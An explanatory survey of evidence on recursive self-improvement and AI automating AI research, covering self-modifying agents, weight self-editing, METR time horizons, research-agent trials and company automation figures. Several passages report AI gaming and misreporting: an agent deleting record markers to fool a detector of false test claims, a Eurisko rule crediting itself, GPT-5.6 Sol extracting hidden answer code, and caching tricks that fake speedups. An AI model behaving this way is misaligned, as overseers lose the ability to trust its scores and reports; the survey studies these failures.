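*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system whose tasks are closer to real AI research than bug fixing is. In its inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model. In its outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past scores and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent works through the same tasks on the same budget, and it replaces the current one only if it scores higher on data withheld from it.

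In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven succeeded. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by a research agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years. In two further runs, only two and four rewrites succeeded. The final agent of the main run switches between five styles of solution, whereas the original kept refining its best attempt. It also reads short summaries of its work instead of the full history, which made its prompts about one-fiftieth as long on two benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

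Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. One of these, about the core of a weather-forecasting model, resembled nothing in the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on all four, which is much better evidence of transfer than a rising grade on the tasks used for selection. However, a version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four, so the second half of the run did not improve the agent generally.

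Weco's hand-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites in that run, so the run didn't test whether an improved agent is better at finding improvements. To test this, the team started six new runs from the step-47 version, in what they call an ignition test. In three of them that version proposed the rewrites, and in the other three the hand-built agent did. After 50 steps the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. Three runs per agent are too few to detect a modest difference, and the team calls the result inconclusive. Both averages are also close to the main run's final grade of 0.778, so progress on these tasks may have been levelling off whichever agent proposed the rewrites.

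Wen reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. In limited settings, systems have improved how they produce later updates, but existing studies do not establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Writing the training data

A system can also change its weights indirectly by producing the material for its next round of training. In a method called STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on problems for which people had supplied the answers. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process.

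In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a model using its own grades of its answers. Between the first and third trained versions, the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. The model also became better at grading, so each round of training helped the next. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the AI judges used in such comparisons tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may have been stylistic.

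In self-play, a system also invents its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, had one model write programming puzzles and solve them, while an ordinary program ran the code to check the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, so a puzzle it solves a quarter of the time has a reward of 0.75. The exception is a puzzle it never solves, which gets no reward. Since puzzles it always solves get none either, training favors puzzles at the edge of the model's ability. The trained model did better on coding and mathematics benchmarks, but the method works only where a program can check the answer.

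Adam Zweiger and colleagues applied a similar idea to learning facts in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage and wrote notes for its own training. The researchers trained a copy on the notes, tested it on questions without showing it the passage, and rewarded the model for notes that led to good scores. After two rounds, accuracy was 47.0 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent for a model trained on the passage itself. By learning to write better training material, the model improved how it updates itself. But as it learned new passages, it forgot earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

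### Editing the weights directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed training altogether. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics practice problems, and allowed it 20 test runs. The model could write code that changed the weights, but the software blocked any attempt to train. The model found that most of its finished answers were right and that it lost marks mainly by failing to finish. Sometimes it had already found the answer but kept repeating the same sentence until it hit the length limit.

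The model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. On 490 new problems, where the original model scored 57.2 per cent, the edits raised the score by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The largest came from adding the same small number to one setting in 48 layers of the network. That edit reduced the share of answers that hit the length limit from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a fall about as large as the rise in accuracy. It therefore seems mostly to have helped the model finish its answers within the limit, with little sign that the model reasoned better.

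Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. These were eight separate attempts at one round of improvement, so the experiment doesn't meet the criterion of inheritance. The paper's abstract makes the process sound cumulative because it describes accuracy as only rising over eight consecutive sessions. Accuracy never fell because the three submitted edits happened to arrive in order of quality. In the reverse order, the model in use would have got worse with every replacement after the first.

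Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The original model found the damaged part and limited the extreme values in it, but also altered 19 undamaged parts of the network. These changes together raised the copy's score to 33.0 per cent, on problems where the original scored 58.5 per cent. Changing only the damaged part would have raised it to 55.0 per cent.

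Among smaller models of the same family, the one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and stopped working. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and even the largest model withdrew from most of its sessions.

### Improving the training process and the chips

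Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the clearest published case of an AI system speeding up the training of the models it runs on. It keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to generate changes to them, scores the changed programs automatically and adds the promising ones to the collection. AlphaEvolve took a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) used in training Gemini and made it 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

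The gap between the kernel's 23 per cent speedup and the 1 per cent saving in total training time is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck. A 23 per cent increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total, and eliminating its running time would have saved no more than that. Gemini did help to train its own successors slightly faster, but faster training does not by itself make them better at suggesting changes.

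In 2023, researchers at Google used an automated search to find Lion, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. This was AI improving AI, but it was not recursive, because the search program did not get better at searching.

AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and engineers included the change in a later design. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), OpenAI reported improvements of up to about 14 per cent in a combined measure of a chip's power use, performance and area. A better circuit can speed up every model that runs on the chip, but only after the chip has been manufactured.

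### A system can improve only as far as its test can tell

All these systems depend on their verifiers, and if a verifier is wrong, the loop keeps the wrong changes.

Suppose a system is trying to speed up a kernel that takes 10 milliseconds per run. The test runs each candidate 100 times on the same input, checks the output and measures the total time. The existing kernel takes 1,000 milliseconds in total. A rewrite that calculates the answer every time takes 8 milliseconds per run, or 800 in total, so it is 1.25 times as fast. Another candidate calculates the answer once, then returns the stored result for the other 99 runs, at 0.01 milliseconds each. Its total is about 11 milliseconds, so it appears to be 91 times as fast.

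Every output is correct, so the system keeps the second candidate and discards the genuine one. In real training each input is new, so the stored answer is useless and the kernel is no faster, despite its much higher recorded score. Every new candidate now has to beat a factor of 91, which no genuine rewrite can do, so the loop stops making progress.

Srikanth and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. They had agents speed up kernels in an isolated test and then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the gain remained. The original agent's gains were misleading in 55 per cent of cases and the final agent's in 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for this improvement. The drop is encouraging, but the final agent's rate is still high, and there were only 38 cases.

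Systems have also interfered with their scoring. One of Eurisko's rules gained a very high worth by adding its name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. Their detector relied on markers in the agents' records, and one agent got a perfect score by removing them. In 2015, Yampolskiy asked whether parts of a self-improving system, such as its verifier, must stay the same from one generation to the next. These cases are a good reason to keep a system from interfering with its verifier, at least until someone finds a reliable way to check changes to the verifier.

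Random error can look like improvement even when no rewrite exploits flaws in the test. If a system tries 99 rewrites that are all as good as the original, the highest-scoring one will on average beat the original by about two and a half times the test's typical error. A loop that keeps the highest scorer will record this as progress. The final check in Fan and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness. Two of the edits each gained 2.5 points on that check, but on the new problems one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6.

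ELITE suggests that a system can do without task scores for a few rounds, because a capable model can often judge whether a change makes sense by reading the code. In a variant that chose the highest-scoring of the seven candidates, Ren and colleagues got 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but lower results than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. Still, ELITE needs some kind of test. Without the basic checks, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7. The researchers learned only by running the tasks afterwards that two of its accepted updates had done harm.

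### What the testing costs

Good tests take a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that agents processed while they worked through a series of programming tasks and tried to improve along the way. With three elaborate methods of self-improvement, the agents used more tokens on improving than on the tasks in every setting. Verification used between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of those extra tokens.

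Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note about what had gone wrong, and nobody tested whether the note helped. The simple method did at least as well as the three elaborate methods and used 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer tokens overall. On one series of 89 tasks, a method called Meta-Harness solved 77.5 per cent using 763 million tokens, while the note-based method solved 78.7 per cent, or one more task, using 215 million.

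RRSI, one of the elaborate methods, was meant to prevent the narrow learning that the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. It limits the size of each change and screens out those that look tailored to a benchmark. According to Huxiu, RRSI's developers found gains of up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar benchmarks, with about 30 per cent fewer tokens. In one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, however, RRSI solved 61.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66.3 per cent for an agent that never changed, and used almost six times as many tokens. The setups were very different. RRSI's developers improved the agent before testing it, while in Zhang and colleagues' setting it had to learn from a few recent tasks at a time.

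The series were also short, at 15 or 89 tasks, which puts any method with high initial costs at a disadvantage. A company that runs the same agent on millions of tasks could recover the expense of even a small improvement. But the comparison is relevant to whether each round of improvement returns enough to cover the cost of the next. If the remaining gains get smaller, detecting them requires a more precise test. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many trials, so detecting a gain half as large costs about four times as much.

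### Whether a system must be able to model itself

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a deeper reason why present systems stall. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. He concluded that a machine that reproduces itself needs both a description of itself and the machinery to read it.

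The paper argues that sustained self-improvement may similarly require introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and make targeted changes to it. Its main tool is Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938), which implies that for anything a program can do with another program's code, there is also a program that does it with its own. A program can therefore contain a usable description of itself without an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The paper uses the theorem to construct an introspective program, shows that this program is equivalent in a certain sense to the Gödel machine, and proves that no procedure can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement.

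They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection": the models can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they can form and use a complete description of how they work. This fits the behaviour of the smaller Qwen models, which could read all their own weights and still broke themselves, and it suggests that a description is of little use to a system that can't understand it.

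The theorem proves that introspective programs can exist, not that introspection is "the critical threshold", as the paper's title calls it. The paper presents introspection only as a candidate for a necessary condition within its formal setting. The proof about deciding improvements is like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A system can still test any particular change and keep it if the results are good. The 27-billion-weight model found a useful edit despite a very incomplete understanding of itself, and AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training without any model of how Gemini thinks.

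## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

The self-modifying systems worked to raise scores that people had chosen. Improving on the leading models also requires choosing what to study and judging the results. Researchers have tested AI systems on much of this work, from speeding up a given program to writing a full conference paper.

### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

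Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models. It warns against taking the 52-fold speedup as an estimate for real training, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all faced the same task. The comparison with people is looser, because it is based only on how long a person takes to reach a fourfold speedup, not on how much a person could achieve in a month.

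An outside test used code that had far less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the code from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the code about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise.

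METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes volunteers about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It defines an AI system's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the system and people achieve the same improvement. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best system was cheaper than a person only for small improvements. METR stresses that the cost of the human work is very uncertain.

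The two tests used different models, so the starting code doesn't explain the whole gap between 52 times and 1.5 per cent. But experts have already spent years improving a leading developer's training code, so it is more like the speedrun's starting code. The speedrun is therefore the better guide to whether later rounds of improvement would bring worthwhile gains, while Anthropic's test is more useful for judging how quickly the models are getting better at this kind of work.

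### METR's time horizon

METR estimates how a model's chance of completing a software task falls as the time the task takes a skilled person rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. If a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, though it may finish a four-hour task much sooner than a person would.

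*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, or an eightfold rise each year.

The estimates get much less reliable at the top of the scale. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so its true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

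Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent range |
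|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is plausible, but METR inferred it from the model's likely rank rather than by testing automated research. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says that the company's review didn't change any.

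METR published a new version in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

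Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, shares Salvaggio's doubts about tests that include only what a program can check. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. A rising horizon on METR's tasks therefore need not mean an equal rise on the research that produces new models.

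### Research with a score

Anthropic has also tested AI agents on a research problem with a fixed goal but no prescribed method. A weak model is used to train a stronger one, and the agents have to find a training method that lets the stronger model overcome the weaker one's mistakes. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it trained on correct answers. If the method brings the strong model to 70 per cent, it has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

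According to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and scored 0.23. The Decoder reports that the company then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces and a different, deliberately vague starting direction each. The copies shared a forum and could submit methods to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of research, which cost about $18,000.

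The agents had far more working time than the two people, who would have worked 112 hours between them at eight hours a day. The agents showed that they could design and run experiments without help, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The models being trained were very small, at about 4 billion and 0.5 billion weights. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, so the method the agents found was of little use for those models.

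In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents found methods that transferred better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents look for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

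Twenty-eight experienced researchers tried the same problems, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. This comparison favours the agents, since each person had at most eight hours and produced a one-shot method. More surprisingly, the agents did not do measurably better on these problems when they started from the researchers' ideas. But the failures to study were chosen in advance, and public benchmarks already existed for measuring them, which is what "well-characterized" means in the title.

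### Two unpublished research questions

Open-ended research has no such score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and a few have been accepted. But reviewers are inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce. A developer who submits 20 poor ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted and need not mention the others.

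Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't find the answers online. The agent worked on each question and wrote a paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same problem, graded it as they would a conference submission.

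One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate, before the correct answers are available. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate credit for running experiments, and access to the web and several AI reviewing tools.

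The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The engineering exceeded expectations, since nine of the 11 researchers who answered a question about it beforehand had thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

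The research did not. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the paper on personality a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them. The agents went wrong after that, in several ways:

- **They settled on a direction too early.** The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on artificial data, and then argued that no approach of this kind could beat existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".
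- **They did not act on criticism.** Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back and started again.
- **They left time and money unused.** Both spent less than half of their model credit. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.
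- **They lost track of instructions.** Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It found a better dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. This time the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. In a small test of self-redesign, the team also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to redesign the OpenClaw scaffold after watching early trials fail. This failed in much the same way as the research. Fable 5 made sweeping changes on the basis of a single trial, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems.

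Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Several leaders of the project had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Such biases could easily change a borderline decision, but they are a less convincing explanation for scores of 1 and 2. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have led one of them to overstate its negative result.

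Newer models might do better. In early trials, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning, so more reasoning can reduce the weakness at least partly. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more questions, some with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Where checking is slow

AI systems do best where they can check a result quickly. A program can time code in seconds or minutes and score a training method on a benchmark soon after training ends. Reproducing published research also has a known answer. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But nobody can quickly test whether a research question is worth asking or how much evidence would settle it.

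The open-ended tasks also take people much longer, so length could explain some of the failures. METR's November tests suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes far less time than six days of research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

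Training probably accounts for some of this pattern, since reinforcement learning has far fewer scores to work with for research plans than for code or mathematics. A reliable AI reviewer of research could supply the missing scores. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment kept rejecting bad papers, but every final paper they reviewed was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Training against such a reviewer would teach a model nothing, because every paper would get the same score.

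Work that is hard to check is also a problem when it appears to succeed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to keep their successors under control. It argues that people and AI systems could miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the successor was safe, even if no system was trying to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were honest about their weak results, so graders had little difficulty spotting the failure. A hidden mistake in a persuasive paper would be harder to spot.

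### Choosing the next step

The most direct evidence that research judgement is improving comes from Anthropic. The company found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion.

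Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The figure for 2024 was 22 per cent, according to Anthropic posts reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. With 129 cases, the typical random error in each figure is about four percentage points. The rise since 2024 is therefore far too large to be chance, but the 13-point difference between the last two models is less certain.

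The test behind the 64 per cent figure included only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held generally, over two-thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be bad for the model to make the better suggestion more than half the time. The judge was also a Claude model, and it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

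This is evidence that the gap is narrowing on one part of research judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation that a person has already started. It is much weaker evidence of how well models choose what to investigate. It also doesn't test whether a model would abandon a failing project after days of work, which the agents in the shadow evaluation never did.

Anthropic thinks AI systems may eventually learn research taste, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time. It also argues that AI could speed up progress a lot even if they don't, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI takes over the rest, the same researchers could direct 20 times as much work.

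That calculation assumes there is enough compute to run 20 times as many experiments. If there isn't, choosing the right ones matters more. According to McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR concluded in its November assessment of Anthropic that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how much of the work at leading developers is open-ended research like their two questions, and how much is steady improvement towards a goal that a program can score.

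## Company records, outside assessments and expert surveys

Only the developers know in detail how much of their own research AI already does. They publish some information about inputs, such as how much code an AI system writes or how many projects it leads, but much less about outcomes, meaning how quickly each new model improves on the last. Inputs can rise a lot without much change in outcomes.

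### Code written and projects led

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

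Neither figure measures progress. If an AI system writes 80 of the 100 lines a team produces each day, but people spend the time saved on checking them, the team is no faster. Extra lines may also be less useful than the first ones. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. It covers projects that Claude leads under human supervision.

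Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they could inflate the index by crediting Claude with too much. If the true share were 18 per cent and the models wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the rest, the index would show 26 per cent. But the same rate of error would have produced a figure of about 10 per cent in February, when the index showed less than 1 per cent. This error alone therefore can't explain the rise, unless the models or the kind of work changed in between.

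The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends. Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The two published shares fit very different futures. If the index keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work keep growing by the same factor, the index will pass 90 per cent in February 2027. It could also stall if Claude has taken over the easiest work first.

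OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, reported by Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

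That rate doesn't tell us how much time the agents save. Suppose they complete 100 six-hour tasks and people step in on 60. If each intervention takes 20 minutes, people spend 20 hours on 600 hours' worth of work. If each takes five hours, they spend 300 hours and save only half the time. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, towards which it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

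### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours. The other 60 hours are unchanged, so the project takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to the R&D Automation Index. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest went on as before, the staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger gain would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

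These figures assume that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they might do more of the tasks that now take less time. A researcher who used to think for a week before coding one version of an idea can now code ten and see which works. The gain could then exceed 1.6 times, if there is enough compute to run all ten.

### Asking the staff

Companies have tried to find the overall effect by asking the people who do the research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. Its criticisms were quite specific:

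- The sample was too small.
- The framing was poor and the choice of answers too coarse.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

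METR also cited its own earlier research showing that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a 2025 trial, it let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools on a random selection of tasks in their own open-source projects. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

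Small samples also make survey results imprecise. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an Anthropic survey in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Even if those 18 had been a random sample, the share of all researchers with that opinion could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter.

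By October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to informal polls on Slack, the company's workplace chat service. The Indian Express reported that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

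### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure outcomes directly. Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its models, but METR takes no payment for such work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data that outsiders never see, including unreleased models' scores, the compute used for different kinds of training, records of algorithmic progress, and which employees had contributed which gains. Anthropic withheld a little information it considered too sensitive.

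METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models improve at a steady pace, their scores plotted against their dates lie close to a straight line. METR compared the slope of the line before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how the result changes with the method:

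| Comparison | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.1 means almost no change, so the result depends a good deal on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

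METR had scores for three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7, given in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer models. Thezvi notes that the internal models rule out an interpretation that the public models alone could support, in which there was a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

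A mixture of the two is harder to exclude. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The analysis is informal and uses only a handful of points. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope is important because a steeper slope means the improvement is continuing. The jump may not be repeated, since Mythos began a new and larger family of models and a developer gets the benefit of moving to a larger family only once.

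Anthropic's earlier analysis of Mythos Preview shows how much such estimates can depend on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on one jump in the score. The latest data are more reliable because they cover a longer period, but a year is still short.

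METR says its figure could also be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

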